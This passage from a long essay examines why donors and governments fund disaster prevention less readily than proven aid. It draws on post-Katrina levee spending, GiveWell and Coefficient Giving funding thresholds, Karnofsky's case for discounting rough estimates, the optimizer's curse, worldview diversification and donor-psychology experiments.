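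California's levees are a clearer example. In January 2005 state experts called the risk of flooding in the Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but little happened. Katrina struck Louisiana that August. In November 2006, after a campaign that invoked New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. They had learned almost nothing new about their own rivers from the hurricane. They approved the money in a hurry, but the remedy was sound because engineers did know how to repair levees.

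Interest in flood defences faded quickly after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, even in New Orleans. Healy and Malhotra cite a poll from late 2006 in which 30% of residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called them the top concern. The questions differed, which explains some of the fall. After an earlier hurricane, Betsy, in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck.

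Ordinary disasters don't seem to set off the cycle. Across all counties, preparedness spending did not rise significantly after local damage, so a disaster probably has to dominate the national news before spending rises. A famous disaster of one kind can also take money from preparations for another. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a head in the three years before the 2000 election to 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election, after the September 11 attacks. Grants to fire departments, made mostly with terrorism in mind, more than offset the drop.

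Attention can also arrive without a disaster, as it did for AI after ChatGPT's release. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein sees an opportunity in reminding people of what has gone wrong elsewhere, which can persuade them to take precautions. He adds that vivid reminders can also lead to pointless precautions.

### Officials, voters and cost-benefit analysis

Some prevention gets funded with almost no public attention. Probably few British voters were demanding bird-flu vaccine in December 2024. Officials made the case for it, and they may respond to arguments that would not persuade voters.

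Toby Ord and Elliott Thornley discussed this in the same forum comments where Ord criticised the $400 billion package. Ord thought that cost-benefit analysis had some influence on civil servants, who must apply official tests to fairly routine choices, but little on voters or elected politicians. He wrote that many of the people who would benefit from such tests find them boring or even repellent. He expected concern for future generations to move the public more. Thornley replied that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for which measures governments should fund, and that campaigners were free to use other arguments to secure the funding. Ord concluded that their views were fairly close.

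They differed more over how far a government may go beyond what its voters want. Thornley thought it would be both wrong and impractical for a government to impose costs far beyond what its citizens would pay to protect themselves and others. Ord answered that people admire leaders who see a danger before the public does and persuade them to act. He also doubted that a small, inefficient safety measure, such as spending $10 million to save a tenth of a life in expectation, was undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said that his objection applied only when the excess was large in absolute terms. That leaves officials considerable freedom to fund protection with a low total cost on weak evidence, since Ord's example works out to $100 million per life, about seven times the US transport department's figure.

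The survey evidence partly supports Ord. When Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for putting prevention first, the most persuasive was that disasters cause enormous losses and the government must do what it can to prevent them. But the second most persuasive was efficiency, and several people volunteered the proverb about an ounce of prevention. Voters seem to accept the conclusion of a cost-benefit analysis when it is expressed as common sense. Gilens and colleagues did not ask whether they would accept one that depends on a guess about a 0.1-point fall in the risk of catastrophe.

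### What donors risk instead

Donors don't face elections, but they can lose their reputations, though they tend to do so for different reasons than politicians. If a pandemic kills thousands, the public asks what the health minister did beforehand, but hardly anyone asks why a particular foundation was paying for malaria nets instead of pandemic preparation. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Russia invaded Ukraine the following year and threatened to use nuclear weapons, but voters had no way to hold the foundation to account for the timing of its exit.

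Donors are more exposed to criticism when they act. A foundation looks foolish if it spends millions on a project that achieves nothing, and worse if the project backfires. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, partly to gain influence over how the laboratory handled safety. Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy of helping to speed up the technology it was worried about.

A donor who fears criticism has a reason to prefer programmes that have done well in trials, because the donor can cite those trials in defence if the results disappoint. The fear should be strongest at an organisation like GiveWell, whose donors can take their money elsewhere, and weakest at one with a few committed backers, like Coefficient Giving. Their choices fit that pattern, but two organisations are a very small sample, and they have different goals. Researchers have studied how voters respond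 to prevention far more closely than how prevention affects donors' reputations.

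## Why do donors compare prevention with proven aid?

Even a donor with no reputation to protect has a reason to demand more of prevention than a government does. If the donor's budget is fixed, funding prevention means giving less to the best alternative. When that alternative is a bed-net programme that saves a life for about $5,000, a prevention project has to do better, however worthwhile it looks on its own.

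### How the alternative sets the bar

*GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* describes how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set a minimum return for its grants. In 2015 it compared them with giving cash to people in extreme poverty, because it could give away very large sums that way. The average American had about $34,000 a year, while a typical recipient had about $290. After overheads, the money needed to double one American's income for a year could double the incomes of about 106 recipients. If doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, a dollar does about 100 times as much good for the recipient as for the American. A grant to raise American incomes therefore had to produce at least $100 for every dollar spent.

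GiveWell then found more charities that it rated 5 to 15 times as good as cash and that still needed money. With this better alternative available, Open Philanthropy thought its bar should rise from $100 of benefit per dollar to about $1,000. Its staff had made rough calculations for 33 of its larger grants in American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million in all. All 33 met the $100 bar, but only eight met the $1,000 bar.

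Open Philanthropy suspected even these calculations were too optimistic, because programme officers had made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. None of this applied directly to preventing catastrophes. By then, Open Philanthropy no longer formally used the cash benchmark for all its giving, because animals and future generations were hard to include in the comparison.

### Why the bars fell in 2026

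GiveWell and Coefficient Giving both lowered their cost-effectiveness thresholds in 2026, mainly because they expected to have more money. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains that GiveWell sets its threshold at the level where it expects to be able to fund every qualifying programme it finds. As its funding forecasts rose, it cut the threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, which it thought might add around $90 million in grants this year. A programme rated at 7 times the benchmark, too low to qualify in January, would have qualified in the summer on the same evidence.

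Coefficient Giving doubled its limit to about $100 per healthy life-year in July, mainly for the same reason. It expected more money from Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) and other donors. That month it also increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. If those donors will soon be competing for the same programmes, it makes sense to fund the cheapest ones now and give charities time to grow. Much of the expected money depends on the value of very volatile assets, so Coefficient Giving could lower the limit again.

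Coefficient's two lesser reasons were that Good Ventures wanted to spend faster and that advanced AI might make the world so much richer that aid would be less useful later. None of Coefficient's reasons concerned how well nets work.

GiveWell (2026) now estimates that the cash programme on which it used to base its benchmark is three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. It redefined the benchmark in November 2025 so that the level stayed about the same. A programme that barely meets the current threshold is therefore only one and a half to two times as cost-effective as that cash programme. GiveWell could keep the level about the same because a funder needs to compare a programme with the best one it would otherwise have to turn down, and for GiveWell that isn't cash.

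Coefficient also wanted its bar to match GiveWell's. By Coefficient's conversion, its new bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, while GiveWell's bar is 6 times. Coefficient would therefore pay $100 for a healthy life-year while GiveWell was turning down programmes that could provide one for about $80. Moving $1 million from the $100 programmes to the $80 ones would gain about 2,500 healthy life-years.

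Lowering the bar for funding also helps prevention. GiveWell would pay roughly $7,400 to save a life at 8 times the benchmark and $9,900 at 6 times. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $16,000 per life on their best guess, so the lower bar brought it closer to passing without any new evidence about whether it would work.

### Why finance ministries rarely ask the same question

Finance ministries also have limited money, but they rarely ask whether a vaccine reserve does more good than the best alternative use of that money. A project that returns £1.50 for each pound spent passes a standard cost-benefit test, even if another would return £5. Governments can also borrow or raise taxes, so a new project need not displace the best alternative.

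Government ministers negotiate a separate budget for each department, so defence officials don't have to show that a submarine would save more lives than a hospital. The cheapest lives to save are mostly abroad, and health ministers aren't responsible for people there.

Public bodies do compare programmes within a single field. NICE compares treatments that compete for the same health budget, and the Washington State Institute for Public Policy publishes the costs and benefits of many American social programmes, but neither compares these with preventing a war.

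Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that he did not expect ever to have to choose in practice between a charity that reduced existential risk and one that relieved poverty. He thought most precautions against biological weapons were a job for governments or scientists, and that the military would probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars once the danger was clear. Coefficient Giving now makes that choice on a large scale, and expects to commit about as much to AI safety and related work in 2026 as it has promised to GiveWell's recommendations.

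### Karnofsky's case against rough estimates

Donors who compare two costs per life saved usually trust both figures equally. Holden Karnofsky argued in the 2011 essay that this was a mistake. He was answering people who multiplied several guesses together, called the result unbiased and treated it as the expected value. Some had told GiveWell that preventing human extinction was so valuable that any imaginable chance of success would justify a donation.

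Karnofsky began with an example from the review site BeerAdvocate, which calculated each beer's score as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews would score 3.97, while one with a hundred would score 4.88. A few excellent reviews are weak evidence that a beer is excellent, so the site kept the beer's score close to the average until more people had reviewed it.

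The same correction works for charities. A donor starts with a prior, which is a belief about how good programmes of this kind tend to be, and then receives an estimate for one programme. Both are uncertain. The standard deviation measures how uncertain: if errors follow a bell curve, the truth lies within one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Amodei worked out how to combine the two, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance:

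adjusted value = (prior ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ estimate variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ estimate variance)

Suppose a donor's prior is that programmes are worth 1 unit per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that a prevention project is worth 100, with a standard deviation of 50. If each figure is weighted by the inverse of its squared standard deviation, the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate gets 1/2,500, or 0.0004. The adjusted value is (1 + 0.04) ÷ 1.0004, or about 1.04. For a health programme with an estimate of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the two weights are equal and the adjusted value is 3. The health programme's adjusted value is almost three times the prevention project's, although its original estimate was a twentieth as high.

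This gives a donor who cares only about expected value a reason to want trials. A good trial reduces the standard deviation of the estimate, so the donor can discount the estimated benefit less. The two parts of the evidence bar then depend on each other, because weaker evidence requires a larger estimated benefit.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. But if the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself, an estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01, so a more extravagant threat deserves less weight. Karnofsky thought this showed that multiplying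 a wild guess by 1% wasn't cautious enough, because the right discount depends on how rough the guess is and how far it lies from the prior.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that this was an argument against calculating expected value badly, not against maximizing it. Amodei thought the disagreement was more fundamental, because explicit calculations were often too hard to do well and donors might choose better using common sense and rules of thumb. Karnofsky agreed that the formula was mainly an argument for caution, and said he couldn't usefully put a number on his own prior.

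### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the best of many options makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. With 30 such options, the gap would be about 2. This optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulations in 2007.

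*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, 15 of them well studied and 15 speculative. In both groups, the true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-studied programmes and 200 for the speculative ones. An evaluator who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and was usually wrong to do so. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives.

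Smith and Winkler's remedy is also to shrink each estimate towards a prior, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". When the prior is zero, as in titotal's model, this means multiplying each estimate by a single factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true effects)²)

This gives 0.8 for the well-studied programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so a speculative programme must look four times as good to rank equally. With the correction, the evaluator saved more lives than with any of the simpler strategies.

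The factor depends on the ratio between the spread of true effects and the spread of errors, so a programme with large errors can still have a high factor. If the true effects of speculative programmes had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, their factor would rise to 0.8, the same as for the well-studied ones. Supporters of hits-based giving believe something like this, that untested projects vary much more in how much good they do. Researchers can compare many measured results to see how much malaria programmes differ, but nobody has measured either spread for AI risk work.

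GiveWell manually adjusts the headline results of studies according to how much it believes them, and *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* lists these adjustments. It takes the trials of preventive malaria medicine roughly at face value, but counts only 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A and 13% of the effect of deworming on adult income. A finding that deworming raises income by 10% therefore goes into the model as 1.3%. Noah Haber, who won a prize from GiveWell for criticising its methods, proposed ranking programmes by a pessimistic estimate instead, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell answered that this would penalise uncertainty twice. It admitted that it couldn't tell whether its own adjustments made its estimates more accurate, because it almost never observes the true effects.

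In 2025 GiveWell and Coefficient Giving each assessed a sample of the other's grants to test how much their judgements differed. Coefficient's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that Coefficient rated GiveWell's grants 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. The two funders have similar aims, but they disagreed much more about Coefficient's own grants, many of which were for policy and research and had weak evidence behind them. Coefficient rated these roughly three times as highly as GiveWell did. The exact figure means little, because the difference had been only 27% three years earlier, with different staff and different grants. Coefficient then gave equal weight to both sets of researchers and, after this and another revision, rated GiveWell's recommendations 44% more favourably.

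### How much depends on the prior

The project rated at 100 does badly in Karnofsky's formula mainly because of the shape of the prior. A bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 makes a true value of 100 practically impossible. A donor who held that prior would have to reject even strong evidence that the crop research behind the Green Revolution had done extraordinary good.

Cost-effectiveness is usually the product of several factors, such as how many people a programme reaches and how much it helps each of them. The blog post *Effectiveness* explains that multiplying many independent factors produces a log-normal distribution, in which most programmes are modestly cost-effective and a few are many times better. Ord wrote that he would assume roughly this distribution for health programmes in poor countries, and Open Philanthropy found a similar one in five published collections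 of cost-effectiveness estimates. In those collections, one standard deviation corresponded to a five- to tenfold difference in cost-effectiveness, though errors in the estimates probably exaggerated the difference.

Suppose that about two-thirds of programmes lie within a factor of ten of a typical value of 1. The prevention estimate of 100 is also accurate to within a factor of ten about two-thirds of the time. The prior and the estimate now get equal weight, so the adjusted estimate is 10, the midpoint between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. The health programme's estimate of 5 is accurate to within about 20%, so the prior hardly changes it.

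| Prior | Prevention project (estimate 100) | Health programme (estimate 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.04 | 3 |
| Log-normal (middle value) | 10 | 5 |

The ranking has reversed, but it would reverse again if the prevention estimate were 100 times too high, because the corrected figure would be about 2.5. An error of that size is quite possible for an AI project.

These are middle values, and a few enormous successes can pull the average far above them. With this prior, the average programme is worth about 14 before anyone has studied it, nearly three times as much as the proven health programme. A donor who took that literally would give to untested programmes at random. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) made a version of his argument using distributions with very long tails, and found that a sufficiently vague estimate still had almost no effect on the prior.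 But he worked with middle values, because he thought the averages from such distributions were unrealistically high. That judgement is reasonable, but it assumes an answer to how often enormous successes occur, which is much of what he and his critics disagreed about.

Donors should discount rough estimates, but the mathematics doesn't determine by how much. Under Karnofsky's formula, prevention is worth less than bed nets only if the donor already believes that very large successes are extremely rare.

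### Governments' estimates need the same discount

Smith and Winkler's argument applies to decisions in general, and officials' estimates of what prevention can do are at least as rough as donors'. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, the benefits of their package are about 1.6 times its cost. If the Treasury multiplied those benefits by 0.2, the factor for speculative programmes in titotal's model, the ratio would fall to 0.32 and the package would fail a cost-benefit test. The most favourable ratio, a little over 20, would fall to about 4 and still pass. The 0.2 comes from an invented example, but the calculation shows that even with a high price on a life, prevention can pass after such a discount only if its estimated benefit is far above its cost.

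The optimizer's curse may be somewhat milder for governments. A health ministry preparing for influenza chooses among a few vaccines and drugs, while a donor can search the whole world for the best opportunity. The more options a donor compares, the more likely it is that the top option ranks first because of an error in the estimates. A donor who is free to choose any cause therefore has good reason to be more sceptical than an official who isn't. Officials should still be sceptical, particularly when the department that wants the money also writes the estimate.

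### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving avoids some of these comparisons by dividing its money among several outlooks, an approach it calls worldview diversification. A worldview in this sense is a set of assumptions about whose welfare matters and how to improve it. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four:

- one that favours measurable improvements in people's health and income;
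- one that aims to prevent global catastrophes;
- one that aims to speed up science and technology;
- one that counts the welfare of animals as well as people.

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) uses chickens to explain why it is so difficult to rank causes on a single scale. GiveWell estimated at the time that bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100. By Karnofsky's rough figures, campaigns against caging hens gained the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for one cent. Someone who values both years equally should think the campaigns 10,000 times as good per dollar, but someone who thinks hens don't matter should think them worthless, and no trial could settle that disagreement.

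Karnofsky also argued that donors can have reason to diversify even if they believe all outlooks can be compared on one scale. Suppose there are ten outlooks, one of which is five times as good as each of the others, and that giving any of them ten times as much money only doubles the good it does. Putting all the money into the best one produces 5 × 2, or 10 units of good. Dividing it equally produces 5 + 9, or 14. Diversifying is better as long as the best outlook is less than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails if one outlook is better by orders of magnitude, as many people who worry about human extinction believe.

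His other argument was about fairness. He imagined people with different values bargaining before any of them knew who would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' causes. On his assumptions about diminishing returns, the rich person would lose at most half of what they could otherwise achieve, while the others would gain a lot.

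When donors set aside a separate budget for catastrophic risk, a grant for AI safety competes with other ways to reduce that risk, and its supporters don't have to show that it saves lives more cheaply than bed nets. This helps to explain how Karnofsky could argue strongly against trusting rough estimates and later lead an organisation that spent heavily on AI risk. In 2016 he said the organisation's work on AI would more likely than not have no impact.

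But Coefficient still has to decide how large each budget should be. It bases the division on how credible it finds each outlook, and admits that it will therefore fail to maximize its impact by any single standard. Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that money divided this way could probably be moved in ways that would be better by every outlook's standards. To find those moves, Coefficient would have to compare areas, which the separate budgets were meant to avoid. Trades between outlooks are another option, but Sempere regards them as a patch on a flawed approach.

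Coefficient's leaders disagree about whether GiveWell's safer grants deserve extra credit for balancing riskier ones. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees some extra value in that balance, while his colleague Otis Reid thinks that comparing cost-effectiveness already captures it. When they raised the commitment to GiveWell in July, they compared it with Coefficient's other health and wellbeing grants and moved money to bring the two cost-effectiveness thresholds together, but they did not do the same for bed nets and AI safety.

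Separate budgets are easier to defend for hens and people than for malaria and AI. Malaria kills people, as an AI catastrophe would, so a donor can use Shulman and Thornley's figures to compare work on the two in lives saved. Future generations complicate the comparison, but much of the disagreement is about a factual question, how far a grant would reduce the risk. Coefficient has only postponed that part of the comparison by keeping the malaria and AI budgets apart, and it would have much less reason to do so if it had a good estimate of the reduction.

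Small donors can't postpone the comparison as large funders can. Karnofsky thought diversification made sense for very large funders but not for someone who gives $100,000 a year, because a gift of that size won't exhaust the best opportunities in any one cause. Such a donor has to choose between a programme supported by trials and a project that might do far more good or none at all.

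## Why do donors want results they can trace to their gift?

Some donors would choose the proven programme even if they were certain that the riskier project did more good on average. They want to know that their own gift achieved something, and they can almost never find that out when they give to prevent a disaster.

### Wanting the world to go well and wanting to have helped

Donors usually don't distinguish between wanting good to be done and wanting to do it themselves. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine Jacinta, who sees a child drowning and jumps in before a better-placed rescuer can, because she wants to save the child herself. They argue that a benevolent person wants the child to be safe and doesn't mind who does the rescuing.

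Few donors behave like Jacinta, and one who simply gives where she expects to do the most good will normally choose as a benevolent person would. The trouble starts if she also dislikes the risk of having achieved nothing. In a version of another of the philosophers' examples, a coin toss decides how well the world goes, and a donor can fund one of two programmes:

| State of the world | Heads | Tails |
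|---|---|---|
| No gift | 10 | 0 |
| Steady programme | 20 | 10 |
| Rescue programme | 10 | 21 |

The steady programme adds 10 units of good either way, while the rescue programme adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. The world therefore has an even chance of ending up at 20 or 10 with the steady programme, and at 21 or 10 with the rescue programme. The rescue programme is better however cautious the donor is about the state of the world. Decision theorists say that it stochastically dominates the steady one, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level and a better chance of reaching some level. But a donor who fears having achieved nothing may still prefer the steady programme. The rescue programme resembles disaster prevention because it helps only when things would otherwise have gone badly.

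Several such donors can also do worse as a group. Greaves and colleagues show this with two people, and their example also works with ten. Suppose ten donors have $1 million each, and there are ten rival designs for a vaccine. Exactly one design will work and save 3,000 lives, but nobody knows which. Each donor can either develop one design or buy nets that will certainly save 200 lives.

| What all ten donors fund | Total lives saved | Each donor's chance of saving anyone |
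|---|---|---|
| Nets | 2,000 | 100% |
| A different vaccine design each | 3,000 | 10% |

A vaccine design saves 300 lives on average, more than the nets do. But suppose a donor's satisfaction rises with the square root of the lives she saves, a common way to model dislike of risk. She then expects 14.1 units of satisfaction from the nets and only 5.5 from the vaccine design. All ten donors therefore buy nets, and on average 1,000 more people die than if all ten had funded vaccine designs.

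Greaves and colleagues find the same problem when donors dislike not knowing the odds. Suppose two donors each bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, one on red and the other on black. Each can choose an urn with 50 balls of each colour or an urn with an unknown mixture, where a win saves slightly more lives. If both choose the same urn, they bet on the same ball and exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the unknown mixture. But each donor, thinking only of her own bet, may prefer the known odds. A trial gives donors something closer to known odds, whereas Greaves and colleagues think the effectiveness of most work against man-made extinction risks is much more a matter of guesswork.

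A donor may want her life to mean something, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has argued that an altruist can reasonably refuse to bet on a tiny chance of enormous good. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1,000 gift to their package would have about a one-in-400-billion chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues don't say it is wrong to want to make a difference, but they answer that if helping others gives the donor's life meaning, it is strange for her to find more meaning in an option that is worse for those people.

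Their evidence that donors think this way is anecdotal. They accept that many people who prefer global health simply don't believe the high estimates for preventing extinction, and the optimizer's curse is a good reason to doubt those estimates.

### Donors who mind when others give

*A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) presents an economic model of an "impact philanthropist", a donor who wants to make a difference personally and who, in Duncan's words, "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves". A donor who cares only about the outcome is pleased when someone else pays for it, and one who enjoys the act of giving can enjoy it whatever others do. But an impact philanthropist can be worse off when others give, because their gifts leave less for him to put right.

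Impact philanthropists may give less in total if they cooperate. They also come into conflict with charities, because a donor would prefer his gift to go to a single need he can identify as his, and the charity would rather spread it across many. Some child-sponsorship charities deal with this by matching each donor with a named child but spending much of the money on the child's whole community.

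GiveWell also asks what other funders would have paid for, as it did with the Congolese nets, but it does so to find where a dollar saves the most extra lives. An impact philanthropist would care how much of the result came from his own gift even if that didn't affect how many people survived. Prevention offers him very little, since a gift to a national disease-monitoring system pays for a small part of something that millions of taxpayers also fund.

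Some evidence suggests that donors care whose money pays for the good a charity does. In *Impure Impact Giving*, Hungerman and Wilhelm used real donations to compare how people respond to matching gifts and to tax rebates. Their estimates did not fit the existing models of giving, and they proposed one in which donors value the money they give differently from the matching money it attracts.

### Do people give more when they see trial results?

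Donors mostly don't want results they can trace to their gift. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested this in *The Effect of Effectiveness* (2017), using a real mailing for Freedom from Hunger, a charity that offered poor women small loans and business training. All the letters told a story about someone the charity had helped. One version added an emotional passage about a woman named Sebastiana and her young son. The other instead described rigorous studies in Peru, which had found that women's profits grew when they received training as well as loans.

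*Analytical (impact) information → generosity*, Reinstein's review of such experiments, reports that about 14% of people gave and that the research paragraph barely changed that figure. The average donation was $2.35 higher with the paragraph, against a mean of $14.17, but the margin of error easily included zero. When Karlan and Wood limited the influence of very large gifts, the average was seven cents lower with the paragraph.

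Karlan and Wood found that people who had previously made large donations gave more after reading about the research, while those who had made small ones gave less. This would fit the idea that serious donors want evidence, but the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance, so the pattern could be due to chance. Reinstein also points out that they added evidence and removed emotion at the same time, and that the letter did not include an estimate of how much good a dollar would do.

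*The Impact of Impact Information on Donor Behavior*, by David Reinstein and his co-authors, reports much larger experiments on telling donors what a dollar would achieve. An American relief charity sent Thanksgiving emails to 182,594 people in 2018 and 79,754 in 2019, and a random half of each group saw this information. In 2018 the figures were unrealistically good, and they increased the number of gifts by somewhere between 50% and 150% of the average rate, which was 5.4 per 1,000 emails. In 2019 the figures were more realistic, and their effect was probably close to zero or negative, though the plausible range ran from a fall of 80% to a rise of 40%. In a mailing for a Swiss charity, the effect was small at most.

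Accurate figures may disappoint people who think lives are cheap to save. GiveWell's top charities need more than $2,000 to save one. In an online experiment by Mulesky (2020), people divided an imaginary $100 between a charity described to them and an unnamed alternative. They gave the charity most when they read that it saved a life for every $150. They gave less when the figure was $2,000, and not clearly more than when they saw no figure. They gave least when they read that a study had found no effect.

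Trial results may neither help nor harm fundraising much. Psychologists long believed that facts could reduce giving by distracting people from a moving story. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let 159 people donate up to $5 for famine relief. A little girl's photograph and story raised more than twice as much as facts about food shortages, and adding the facts to her story removed most of the advantage. But UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the advantage of a single named victim did not hold up in field experiments or in a study whose methods reviewers had approved beforehand.

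*Impediments to Effective Altruism* (Berman and colleagues, 2018) found that effectiveness had only a limited influence on which charity people chose, even when it was easy to compare. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Making an impact* (Metzger and Günther, 2019), people could ask for several kinds of information about a donation. They asked least often about its effect on the recipients' welfare, and more often about who the recipients were and what the charity spent on administration.

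Donors seem to respond to a simple verdict from someone else. Yörük (2016) compared charities that had just earned an extra star from the rating site Charity Navigator with those that had just missed it. The extra star raised donations to smaller, lesser-known charities by 19.5%, although the star didn't measure how much good a charity did per dollar. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing cost of impact data could mean 13 percent more bang* describes a 2023 experiment in which nearly 2,000 Americans chose among ten hypothetical charities. When participants had to bear the cost of information themselves, they did less good than they could have. An organisation like GiveWell removes much of that cost.

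Critics have worried that an emphasis on measured results would draw money away from political advocacy, whose effects are hard to trace. *Impacts of Effective Altruism on Donor Behaviour* (Berge, Berge and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a database of economics trials, 301 people in the study read about effective altruism and 302 did not. Reading about it had no effect on gifts to advocacy groups but increased support for charities that work internationally.

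Only a minority of donors therefore seem to want evidence from trials, and many of them use GiveWell. Others may want to feel that they have made a difference without asking for evidence of it. None of these experiments asked donors to choose between a proven programme and disaster prevention that they believed would do more good, so researchers have not yet directly tested whether wanting traceable results keeps people from funding prevention.

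### Why averted disasters resist attribution

Successful prevention leaves no visible result. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the new year as 1900. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the work prevented a disaster or the danger was exaggerated. Countries that prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. That suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, but those countries also benefited from corrections that software companies made for all their customers.

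Many people usually contribute to the same success. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, helped bring about the American programme to dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons by paying for research and meetings on the subject. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar then persuaded Congress to fund the programme, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the weapons on their territory. The effort might have failed if any one of them had not taken part, so each could claim full credit, and the same success would be counted several times.

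Nobody knows what would have happened without the gift, either. Suppose a programme has an even chance of halving a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, and otherwise does nothing. A decade without a catastrophe is about 95% likely if the programme works and 90% likely if it doesn't. Such a decade should therefore raise a donor's confidence that the programme works from 50% to only about 51%.

Greaves and colleagues note that asteroids are a partial exception. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid would have gone if nobody had touched it. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour, a change no one could attribute to luck. If NASA deflected an asteroid heading for Earth, the people who paid for the mission could fairly say what they had prevented. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI or the deliberate release of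 a virus.

### Why a government needs less credit

A government answers for what happens to the whole country. If few people die in an epidemic, the health minister can claim success for the entire response without showing whether the vaccine, the border checks or the weather kept deaths low.

A government can also pay for all ten vaccine designs and be certain of saving 3,000 lives. The United States did something similar in 2020, when it backed several Covid vaccines at once, expecting some to fail. Donors could avoid the problem in the same way if they cared about what they achieved together, but Greaves and colleagues see no obvious reason why that concern should cover only one group of donors rather than everybody.

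This works less well against a single rare catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply a 99.9% chance that their whole $400 billion package would make no difference to whether a global catastrophe happened within the decade. A government that funded all of it would almost certainly have no visible result to show. It has to value the lower risk itself, as a family does when it buys a smoke alarm. Someone cautious about the state of the world may value that especially highly, because prevention helps in the worst cases. But Greaves and colleagues say such caution can count for or against prevention, depending on the details.

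Individual politicians also want credit, but voters rarely give it for protection that everyone shares. A minister can use the national budget to fund work without tracing its results, but may prefer to fund a new hospital with a plaque on it.

### The case for asking anyway

A donor who cares only about the world still has good reason to want traceable results, because she needs them to learn which grants work. *Theory of Good Intentions*, by the economist Niehaus, models donors who never see the outcome of their gifts. In the model, they interpret the evidence in whatever way makes them feel best about their gift, and nothing corrects them. A charity can then lose income by measuring its results, because bad news would undermine a belief that donors enjoy. The people in Mulesky's experiment behaved much as this model predicts, giving least to the charity that reported a failed study.

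Measurement has exposed failures in programmes that sounded convincing. No Lean Season gave poor workers in rural Bangladesh small loans to travel for jobs during the hungry months before harvest. Early trials were encouraging, and GiveWell made it a top charity. A larger trial in 2017 then found no clear effect on migration or income. Evidence Action, the charity that ran the programme, stopped raising money for it and closed it in 2019. Without a comparable test, the staff of a failing pandemic-prevention programme could continue for decades in the sincere belief that it was working.

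Some funders use the requirement to make groups define their goals clearly before giving them money. The Mulago Foundation, which funds work on poverty, asks applicants to state their mission in no more than eight words, such as "prevent HIV infection in Brazil". GOOD magazine quotes the foundation's director, Kevin Starr, as saying that without such a statement the foundation might be unable to tell whether a group was succeeding. A group could meet the word limit with "prevent an AI catastrophe", but the foundation would have no way of knowing whether the group had done it.

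These are reasons to want to know what works, and they don't require the donor to identify her own share. One way to separate the motives is to offer her a pooled fund that measures its results carefully but can't trace them to her gift. A donor who wants to learn should be satisfied with the fund, whereas Duncan's impact philanthropist would prefer a project of his own.

### Partial substitutes

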